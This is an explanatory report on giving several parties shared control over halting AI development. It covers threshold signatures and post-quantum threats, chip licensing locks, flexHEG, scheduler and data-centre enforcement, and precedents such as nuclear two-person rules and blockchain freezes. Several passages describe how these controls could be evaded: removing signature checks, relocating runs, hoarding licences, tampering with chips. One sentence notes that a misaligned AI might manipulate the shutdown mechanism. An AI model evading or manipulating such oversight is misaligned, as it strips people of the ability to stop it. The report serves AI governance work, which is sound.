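This risk became more pressing on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found, including a new quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the findings, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum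 operations, many more than earlier attacks need. The attack matters because it would scale much better against larger versions of certain lattices than cryptographers had expected, and the panel thinks somebody will probably improve it soon. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with the most critical systems.

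In the other development, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies didn't name the vulnerable systems and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders have used a December 2 advisory from the US National Security Agency to try to work out which systems are affected. Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, because the agency told organisations to look for them while still allowing a larger curve, P-384, and an older method, RSA. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) is less sure, since the agency already preferred P-384 and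 larger RSA keys before the advisory. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, went further than Valsorda and advised readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Tsai (2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*) reproduces his post.

Browser makers are treating the smaller curves as a risk. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificate authorities whose own keys use P-256, one of the 256-bit curves.

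If Valsorda is right, four of the five versions of FROST that Connolly and colleagues specify are affected, including the one they recommend. The fifth uses a larger curve, but a quantum computer could break that too. Building any of the five into hardware that has to obey a quorum for ten years would be unwise.

Encrypted weights need protection even sooner, because a thief can copy them now and wait for a way to unlock them, whereas a forged stop order is useful only while machines still accept the old key. If the seats divide the data key directly with Shamir's original method, which uses no elliptic curves or lattices, the division is safe from any mathematical discovery about those systems. The seats still need secure channels for sending the shares and a strong cipher for the weights, and they have to rebuild the data key somewhere to use it.

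For new hardware, CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, and hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics. A machine could require both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. The seat holders would also have to keep both keys working, because losing either would prevent them from issuing a valid order.

The panel also wants designers to make schemes quick to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to replace schemes quickly as the real measure of readiness. When several parties share control, however, whoever can install a new public key can appoint a new quorum, so a chip maker that can update its chips without the other parties' approval could take over the power to halt. Installing a new key should therefore require at least as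 many votes as any decision the key controls. The signatures on updates should also rely on different mathematics from everyday signatures, or an attacker who breaks the everyday scheme could install their own key.

Older equipment may not support any of this. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. If a machine can check orders only with a part that has the same limits, and no software update can add another way to check them, its owner will have to replace the part or control the machine through a newer device.

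## How could a quorum's decision take effect on AI chips?

A quorum's order takes effect only when an operator or a machine carries it out. Suppose three of five seat holders sign an order to halt a training run on 20,000 rented chips. The laboratory could stop the run through its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, or the company that runs the data centre could cut off the chips. The chips could also contain a lock that lets them work only while the seat holders keep approving, though so far such locks exist only as designs.

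### The laboratory's scheduler

The scheduler could check the signature, save a checkpoint, end the job and refuse to restart it until the seat holders agree. It already tracks which chips belong to which run, so it can stop one job without affecting the others. Sastry and colleagues point out that software can enforce rules across a data centre without any change to the chips, and that many cloud companies already run similar software.

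The laboratory's engineers have to cooperate, because they control the scheduler. They could remove the signature check or restart the job under another name, so the seat holders would need evidence that the check was still in place. Some processors can provide this evidence through a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can issue a signed report on the software running there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using this method to produce credible records of how a model was trained.

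But a report covers only the machines that issue it, so the laboratory could run the job on others. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the versions built into AI chips were better suited to tasks on a single chip than to training runs across thousands. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give software controls their lowest readiness rating and warn that these controls may be easier to subvert than other methods.

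### The cloud or data-centre operator

The data centre's operator can suspend the laboratory's account, withdraw the chips or cut the power without the laboratory's help. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms. Barnett and colleagues give controls at the data centre their highest rating, which means they see no remaining technological hurdle.

However, the operator earns money from the run. Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud companies should not decide who gets access to large amounts of computing, because this profit gives them a reason to be too generous. They propose that regulation set the conditions for access and that the companies enforce them, much as companies already shut down illegal online drug markets. For example, a laboratory planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before it got the machines.

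A law could similarly oblige operators to obey any order that carries a quorum's signature. Fines would make disobedience less likely, though not impossible.

The laboratory could also move the run to an operator in a country that doesn't recognise the quorum, or to its own data centre, where it is itself the operator. The quorum's order therefore has to bind every operator that could take over the run.

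Operators can look for hidden runs in the records they already keep for billing, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguise their jobs. Even honest customers would cause false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier mislabeled 5 percent of each kind, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. A flag is therefore enough reason to question the customer, but not to order a halt.

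### Digital votes and vetoes

Sastry and colleagues propose requiring approval before a run starts. Several parties would share control of the "start switch" for very large jobs, to give the riskiest training runs and inference jobs more scrutiny. They would examine the laboratory's plans and sign or refuse, and the chips would begin processing only once every required party had signed. The closest precedent Sastry and colleagues offer is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to open it. They call their proposal speculative and suggest that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

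They are also divided about its effect on power. It would stop a lone developer from imposing a huge risk on everyone else, but it would also let every veto holder obstruct technical progress. They point out that well-meant rules giving many groups a veto have blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the rules' own aims. A government with a veto might also withhold approval for a foreign laboratory's run to win a trade concession. If approval required three signatures out of five, no single party would have a veto.

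Approval at the start gives the quorum no way to stop a run that later becomes dangerous. The quorum could stop such a run only if the chips required new signatures at intervals, as they would under a renewal rule.

The voters also need to know what they are approving. Laboratories keep many details of their training runs secret, sometimes even from most of their own staff, and a leak could help competitors and intensify the race between laboratories. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit what voters see, and they suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use one to prove that a run will stay below an agreed amount of computing while keeping the exact figure secret.

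Such a proof covers only what someone thought to check. It could confirm the size of a training run but would not help a voter understand why a model had begun to behave strangely. If all the seat holders saw only the same few proofs, they would all miss the same problems. They would probably still need some people with direct access to the evidence and a duty to keep it confidential.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of multiparty control as of April 2026. Its open questions include who chooses the signatories, who manages the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't answer and how much delay the approvals would add.

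### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin outlined a scheme in which industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received signatures from all three signers each week. The signers would be major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not in practice approve one machine without approving them all.

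Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI came close to causing a catastrophe. He would support this only if convinced that legal liability for harm was not enough. He sees the all-or-nothing design as an advantage because it makes exemptions for armies difficult, though consumer hardware would be exempt.

The scheme fails the condition that no single party can force a halt, because any one of the three bodies could stop all the hardware by declining to sign. A body could also cause a halt by accident. If each body independently missed one signature in a thousand, the chance of an accidental worldwide halt within two years would be about 27 percent. If the hardware required only two of the three signatures, a halt would take two refusals, and the chance of an accidental one would fall to about 0.03 percent.

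With a weekly interval, hardware could also keep running for up to seven days after the signers decided to stop it. Signers worried about one laboratory's run would have to switch off everyone else's hardware too, including machines that hospitals rely on, so they would probably hesitate even when a halt was warranted. The scheme therefore suits a worldwide emergency better than a dispute over one model. Buterin calls it a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

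### How a chip enforces a licence

A chip that stops itself must be able to detect when its permission has run out. The most detailed designs use offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. The chip can check the licence without an internet connection.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version that might need only a firmware update (firmware is the low-level software that runs a device). The chip must be able to verify its firmware and to keep records in protected memory that the owner can't easily alter. The lock works as follows:

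1. When the chip starts, it checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware and that the firmware isn't an old version without the lock.
2. It looks for a licence, a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work.
3. It checks the signature, confirms that the identity number is its own and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
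4. It records the licence number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter goes down with every cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. Other versions would slow the chip when the licence expired, in one case to 1 percent of its normal performance.

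Because the counter tracks a chip's work rather than time, an owner could save up licences and use them after the parties had voted to halt. Petrie suggests issuing new licences only to owners who can prove they have used the old ones.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) emphasises that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the real authority, however fast or reliable the chip's counter is. Petrie would let several regulators share that role, requiring perhaps two-thirds of them to sign each licence. But the manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulators' public key, so the manufacturer could override the quorum unless the chips also required the quorum's signature on every firmware update.

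*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the lock into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number. The quorum approves further use by signing a licence for that number. Anyone trying to bypass the lock would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

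The main version of this design fixes the public key permanently in the circuit, so nobody can substitute another quorum. With a threshold signature, the quorum's members could change while the key stayed the same. But the blocks check elliptic-curve signatures, and if somebody broke that scheme, no update could repair the chip. Petrie recommends adding blocks that rely on other schemes, including some that use no cryptography.

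### Rules that the parties can update

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG that could distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, which an ordinary licence doesn't do. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that goes in and out. The guarantee processor could enforce rules such as a limit on the computing used to train one model, or a ban on further training until the model passes a safety test.

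The processor would block the AI chip unless it received a signed update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to accept an update only if enough parties named in advance have approved it. Updates that change the approval rule itself should need the most votes, because otherwise a temporary majority could use one to make its control permanent.

Between updates, the parties could control particular devices or runs through operating licences. Petrie and colleagues think the only reliable way to switch off a distant chip is to refuse to renew its licence, because the owner could block a stop order before it arrived. They mention licences that would need signatures from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. Only the majority rule would prevent a single government from forcing or blocking a halt.

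When its licence expires, a chip could fall back on a set of baseline rules instead of shutting down. The report likens these rules to a bill of rights. They might allow chips to run in small clusters, or to run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while its chips blocked other work. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chip, and an approved model might stay allowed even if it later turned out to be dangerous.

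### What exists and what is only designed

Manufacturers have built many of the parts, but the sources describe no AI chip that obeys a quorum.

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud customer | In everyday use |
| Signed firmware and activity counters on AI chips | Built into Nvidia's H100 |
| Licences that unlock features of a processor | Intel has offered them commercially |
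| Testing a model without revealing it to the tester | Prototype on existing secure hardware |
| Offline licensing for AI chips | Detailed design |
| Embedded security blocks | Detailed design |
| Complete flexHEG system | Design, with several unsolved technical problems |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Concept, with no prototype |

The firmware lock could be ready soonest. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a first version would take about three months to develop and that deployment might be possible within a year, but this depended on security features that manufacturers don't fully document.

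New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a guarantee processor to existing machines, for example by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but owners could detach it more easily.

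### Old chips, tampering and false stops

A firmware update could reach some of the chips companies have already bought, but few owners would want an update that lets other people switch off their hardware. Petrie suggests requiring the update for warranty coverage or easier access to future chips, but smugglers would not install it for either reason.

An owner also has plenty of time to tamper with a chip in private. The flexHEG enclosure would erase its secret keys if it detected an intrusion, and could also disable the chip permanently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that making tampering evident is a more realistic aim than making it impossible, and compares this to nuclear inspections. Evidence of tampering may be enough in a registered data centre, where an inspector can find a broken seal and the seat holders can respond, but it does little about a stolen chip that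 no inspector will see.

More sensitive tamper detection would also cause more false alarms. If each chip had a false alarm once a century on average, and each false alarm permanently disabled the chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose about 200 a year. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms as a design goal, not a measured result.

Lost keys or a broken network could halt harmless work on a much larger scale. Petrie proposes backup copies of the keys, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. But long licences delay a warranted halt, and every backup is another key that could be stolen. Sastry and colleagues add that an attacker, or even a misaligned AI system, might manipulate the shutdown mechanism.

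A training run distributed across many data centres might survive the loss of several. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Chips that require licences would still need them wherever they were, but if baseline rules exempted small clusters, a developer could combine many exempt clusters for one run. Limiting how fast the clusters exchange data would help prevent this, at least until training methods needed less communication.

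### Why manufacturers might refuse

Chip makers would have to cooperate years before anyone ordered a halt, but Nvidia publicly rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors and would damage trust in American technology.

There are also commercial reasons to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that tightening security on an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, or changing its supply chain. It considers separate verification hardware as a way to avoid these disruptions.

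Reber's objection is strongest against a switch that one party controls. A quorum makes the key harder to steal or misuse, but a flaw in the lock could let an attacker shut down chips without any key. Manufacturers might accept that risk if they gained customers, and Petrie suggests that a lock could let them sell to buyers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. But foreigners could then switch off those buyers' chips, which many governments would find intolerable.

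### Is the opportunity shrinking?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a Compute Pause Button that would combine chip locks with a system for tracking chips and their users, and laws to authorise the restrictions. The paper argues that the button would fail if any of the three were missing. The button would trigger a pause at a fixed amount of training computation, such as 10^25 operations, because tests for dangerous abilities can miss unknown ones. Experts would revise the limit as algorithms improved. Whoever set the limit would hold much of the power to halt training, so a quorum would need to control that decision too.

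The paper concludes that credible mechanisms already exist and that governments should start building the system now. This seems optimistic about the hardware, some of which the paper says is not ready.

Barnett and colleagues are more cautious. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They assessed five plans for halting or restricting AI and found that all need substantial control over chips and most rely on immature technology. They conclude that a later halt will be difficult, even if the political will exists, unless governments make a significant effort now.

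Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments are losing their ability to restrain AI. Chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling, distributed training is improving, and better algorithms are reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years at the slowest rate, and less than one at the fastest. Chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 years to displace older ones, and in that time the computing needed would fall about 58-fold even at the slowest rate.

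Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still need the largest clusters, even as older abilities become cheap to train. A quorum could therefore continue to halt the leading runs, but this doesn't help with an ability that is still dangerous once it is cheap to train.

Halting the use of a finished model is harder still. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is far easier than containing the model afterwards.

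The argument is stronger on which direction to take than on how soon. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return, and takes this as a reason to act early. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A quorum could begin by issuing legally binding orders to their operators, which would not require new chips.

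## What do two-person rules and shared emergency stops show in practice?

No AI chip is yet controlled by a quorum, so evidence on how shared control works has to come from other fields. Nuclear forces have required two people for dangerous tasks since the Cold War. A quorum of key holders has helped run the internet's address system since 2010, and several blockchains let a small council interrupt a theft. The nuclear rules are the best known, but they mostly exist to prevent an action, whereas a halt requires acting in time.

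### Two people to launch a missile

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a nuclear weapon. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must have passed a reliability screening and know the work well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. By the same standard, a seat holder who can't read a training log would add little to a quorum.

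Many warheads also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents detonation until someone enters the right code. Sastry and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their start switch. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. They let the United States keep control of weapons that its allies physically held. Proposals for licensed AI chips also aim to keep control of hardware that is in someone else's possession.

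A lock can fail if the people who operate it see it as a nuisance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, reported that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Whoever is right, officers who must launch promptly have a reason to weaken a lock, and a laboratory's engineers would have a similar reason to weaken a signature check that kept interrupting their work.

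Launching a Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile, requires a code and two votes, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The code first enables the missile. A crew of two in an underground launch centre must then turn their keys and switches simultaneously to send one vote. The keys are 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, so one person cannot turn both. The second vote must come from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

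Five launch centres, each with a two-officer crew, share control of each squadron of fifty missiles. If two crews' votes launch a missile, an unauthorised launch would take at least four officers, both members of two crews, with the codes. Blocking an authorised launch would require at least one officer in each of four crews to refuse to turn their key. The squadron is thus a two-of-five arrangement in which no crew can force or block a launch alone, although either officer can block their own crew's vote.

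An officer responsible for the codes told Wiese that one crew can try to inhibit a launch it believes is unauthorised, but that several others can override it. Blair described a further rule for a war in which only one centre survived. A lone vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when the timer runs out unless another crew cancels the vote. Another crew can therefore delay or stop a rogue launch, but only if it is still able to act.

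These checks establish only whether the president gave the order, not whether the order is wise. Department of Defense policy makes the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". Advisers may object, but the president doesn't need anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

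The same gap could appear in an arrangement for pausing AI. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, one secretary would decide. Requiring any number of technicians to confirm that the order was genuine would not divide that power unless they could also refuse an order they thought was wrong.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver examined the problem behind these arrangements in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when leaders order it and never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. A coded lock can stop a rogue officer, but it can also stop a loyal one if an attack destroys the link that carries the code. Giving officers the code in advance solves that problem but means trusting more people.

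The officers Wiese interviewed call the two sides of this dilemma "positive control", the ability to launch on the president's order whatever the obstacles, and "nuclear surety", the ability to prevent any other launch. Redundancy gives the Minuteman system some of both. A launch requires two crews, which protects against a rogue crew. There are five crews, with an aircraft in reserve, so losing or corrupting a few doesn't prevent a launch.

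A power to halt AI faces the equivalent dilemma between missed stops and false stops, and redundancy can help there too. But confusion among missile crews usually leaves the weapon in its silo, while confusion among the seat holders lets a training run continue and leaves the danger in place.

### What happened on B-59?

The most famous case of a second person preventing disaster occurred on the Soviet submarine B-59 on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships found it near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but firing required the consent of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused.

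Much of this rests on the memory of Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board. In an account published in Russian in 2002, forty years later, he described Savitsky as exhausted, unable to reach Moscow and convinced that war might have begun. Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but calmed down after talking with Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

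Unlike Orlov, Arkhipov in his own 1997 account placed the greatest danger after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, fired near it and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. A captain who believed he was under attack might have dived and used the weapon. Arkhipov did not claim to have cast a deciding vote. At least one commander of another submarine in the group also disputed Orlov's version.

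It is also unclear whether any formal rule required three officers to agree. The written orders apparently reserved the decision for Moscow, and the commanders remembered their spoken instructions differently. Arkhipov was the submarine brigade's chief of staff, not a regular member of B-59's crew, so his part in the decision is poor evidence that every boat had such a rule.

The case is decent evidence that a respected colleague in the room can restrain others from a dangerous decision, but weak evidence for a voting rule. Even the usual story is about a refusal to act. If the three men had needed to agree unanimously to stop a launch already under way, Savitsky alone could have kept it going.

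### Where a second signature helps

Two-person rules make an action harder, so they protect against a false launch. Applied to stopping AI, the same rule would protect against false stops but make missed stops more likely. If a laboratory and an evaluator both had to approve a halt, the laboratory could prevent it by doing nothing. Even if both parties were honest, they would miss more dangers together than either would alone. If each independently recognised 80 percent of dangers, they would agree to halt for only 64 percent of them.

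For this reason, an Air Force instruction allows people to break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. Somebody who sees a fire, for example, can act without first finding a colleague. The exception doesn't cover war-plan exercises, which people might otherwise use as an excuse to break the rule.

For AI, two-person control fits three decisions in which doing nothing is usually the safer choice:

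- **Access to model weights.** An unnecessary refusal costs some working time, but nobody can recall stolen weights.
- **Starting a large run.** Before the run begins, a refusal wastes no computing, though idle chips and a missed launch date may still be expensive.
- **Lifting a halt.** The run is already stopped, so disagreement keeps it stopped while people investigate. With only two signers, however, either could make the halt permanent, so a larger group is better.

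AI laboratories have adopted two-person rules to control access to model weights. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it announced that access to model weights would require authorisation from two parties. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, so that a thief who got past the approvals would need longer to copy them. OpenAI had described a similar control in 2024, under which access to sensitive resources, including weights, could require approval from several people.

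These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't include how often an approver turns down a request. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards were not designed to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed attackers. Both approvers normally work for the same company, so they can stop a rogue employee from taking the weights but not a chief executive who wants the company to use them. Making an outside evaluator the second approver would change that, but would also give an outsider a say in routine work. A laboratory would also have to decide whether an AI agent can ever count as the second person.

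Two people can agree to break a rule that bothers them both. In 2013 Minuteman crews twice left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two officers slept, though the rules required both to be awake when it was open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, relaying an Associated Press report, adds that the Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy in each case. Approvers on the same engineering team share an interest in finishing a job, just as colleagues on a long shift share an interest in sleep, so outsiders should check the approval records.

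### The internet's root key

The internet's domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that its answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in secure devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. It uses the key at public ceremonies, normally four times a year.

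Fourteen volunteers from the internet community, seven for each site, hold physical keys to safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the device. A ceremony needs cards from three of the seven. ICANN's staff control the building, the safes and the equipment, so the volunteers can't use the root key by themselves either. Another seven people hold parts of a backup key, and five of them would be needed to recover the root key if both sites lost it.

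The ceremonies are an existing example of a renewal, since each one normally produces about three months of signatures for the keys used in daily operation. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would begin rejecting answers. Five of the seven volunteers at a site would have to refuse to prevent a three-card quorum there, and ICANN could still use the other site.

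Accidents have tested the system more than refusals have. In February 2020 a safe in California failed to open, and the ceremony took place four days late, after a locksmith drilled through the lock. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several mailed their keys to ICANN, and its staff carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

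Both solutions kept the internet working but weakened the division of power. Because ICANN held the volunteers' keys, people had to trust it in a way the ceremony was meant to make unnecessary. And for nine months, a refusal to sign would have had no immediate effect. Designers of an AI arrangement should expect similar pressure to issue long renewals during a crisis, and could name deputies near each site to avoid needing them.

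The ceremony would make a poor emergency stop because a refusal takes months to have an effect and then disrupts innocent users everywhere. The volunteers are there to prevent secret misuse of the key, and the open, recorded procedure probably helps prevent it as much as the three-card threshold does.

### Councils that freeze stolen money

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain by running the same program. Some blockchains have a security council whose members can jointly change that program in an emergency. Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has a twelve-member council elected by holders of its token. Nine members must sign to change the core software immediately, so any four can block such a change.

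L2BEAT, a site that rates such networks, expects a council to have at least eight members, a quorum of at least 75 percent, and enough outsiders to block the network's own developers. Those numbers suit a council that can rewrite software, because a bad change could take everyone's money. A quorum that high would cause a council that could only stop things to miss many stops it should make.

In April 2026 a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and moved some of it to the Arbitrum network. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze 30,766 ether, the currency of Ethereum. Contributors to the network wrote the code for the freeze, and council members checked and signed it. The code changed the program that relays messages from Ethereum so that the council could send a transaction as if it were the thief.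 This transaction moved the ether to an address that only a vote of token holders could unlock. The code then restored the original program. All these steps happened in one indivisible operation.

Arbitrum froze part of the ether stolen from Kelp DAO two to three days after the theft. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of what the thief took.

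The council was faster after a much larger theft from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance put the breach at 20:05 UTC on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), put the council's freeze at 00:08 UTC, about four hours later. The freeze covered 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million at the prices listed a week later in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

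The council may have been quicker because it had used the same method in April, though the size of the theft also made it hard to ignore. Companies acting alone were faster still. Tether and Circle issue tokens worth a dollar each and can block any address that holds them. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Tether froze its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle followed three minutes later.

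In October 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in BNB Chain, a blockchain closely linked to Binance, to create about $570 million of its currency. The blockchain's developers contacted the validators, who run its computers, one by one and asked them to stop their machines. The whole chain halted within hours and resumed the next day.

| Case | Who decided | Time after the theft | What the intervention saved |
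|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, 2022 | The validators, at the developers' request | A few hours | Most of $570 million; roughly $100 million had already left |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | Nine of Arbitrum's twelve council members | Two to three days | $71 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | Tether | 37 minutes | $971 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | Circle | 40 minutes | $823 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | Nine of Arbitrum's twelve council members | About four hours | About $30 million |

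The amounts mostly reflect where the thieves put the money, so they don't measure how good each decision-maker was. The times are more informative. Most of the Binance money left in about 20 minutes, before anyone listed in the table acted, which supports letting a single party impose a short hold.

A single decision-maker can also quickly freeze the wrong thing. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Circle obeyed the government order without needing anyone else's agreement, and promptly froze about $75,000 at the listed addresses. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the service's unalterable programs. No court has made a comparable ruling against the Arbitrum council's freezes, but the two cases were easy ones because both involved obvious theft.

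The council doesn't always need to hurry. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of May 24 describes a software flaw that had put no money at risk. About 66 hours passed between the first notice to members and the completed repair. The council can also impose a partial halt. The Korean report *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) says that in October the council, fearing attacks by AI, stopped people from activating new programs written with a tool called Stylus but left existing ones running. The equivalent for a laboratory would be to ban new reinforcement learning runs but let those already under way continue.

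### Complaints about the power

Most of the people who replied to the council's April announcement approved of the freeze, but several were uneasy about how it worked. One, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that used the same route into Arbitrum. The council had removed that ability afterwards, but nine members could restore it at any time. Others complained that the council had published no criteria for using its emergency powers and hadn't disclosed whether outside authorities had asked it to act.

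Greenfield also acknowledged that the alternative, slower votes, has a drawback. Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, relied on such votes and, in his view, couldn't adjust its rules before the damage spread.

The complaint about impersonation matters for AI because the council's power to freeze came from a much broader power to rewrite the software. To avoid this in an AI arrangement, a stop order should only let a quorum stop a run, and it should use different keys from those that approve new software or unlock the weights. A colluding quorum could then stop a run without good reason, but couldn't steal the model.

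### Lifting a freeze takes longer

Arbitrum's council can freeze money, but only the token holders can release it. This protects against nine members keeping the money or giving it to a friend, but it also makes a freeze last far longer than the emergency. Goverland (2026) lists the steps for releasing the Kelp DAO funds: a week of discussion, a preliminary vote, a binding vote of at least 14 days, and several waiting periods, about 49 days in total. If the October release took as long, the freeze would last nearly 300 times as long as the council needed to impose it.

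Investigators suspected North Korean hackers, so people who had won court judgments against North Korea then claimed the money. A US court order of May 1 barred Arbitrum from moving the ether while they pursued it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that token holders supported the release with 90.96 percent of the vote, but they couldn't carry it out. According to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the judge allowed a binding vote and a transfer to Aave's company as a compromise, but the restrictions would still apply to the money there.

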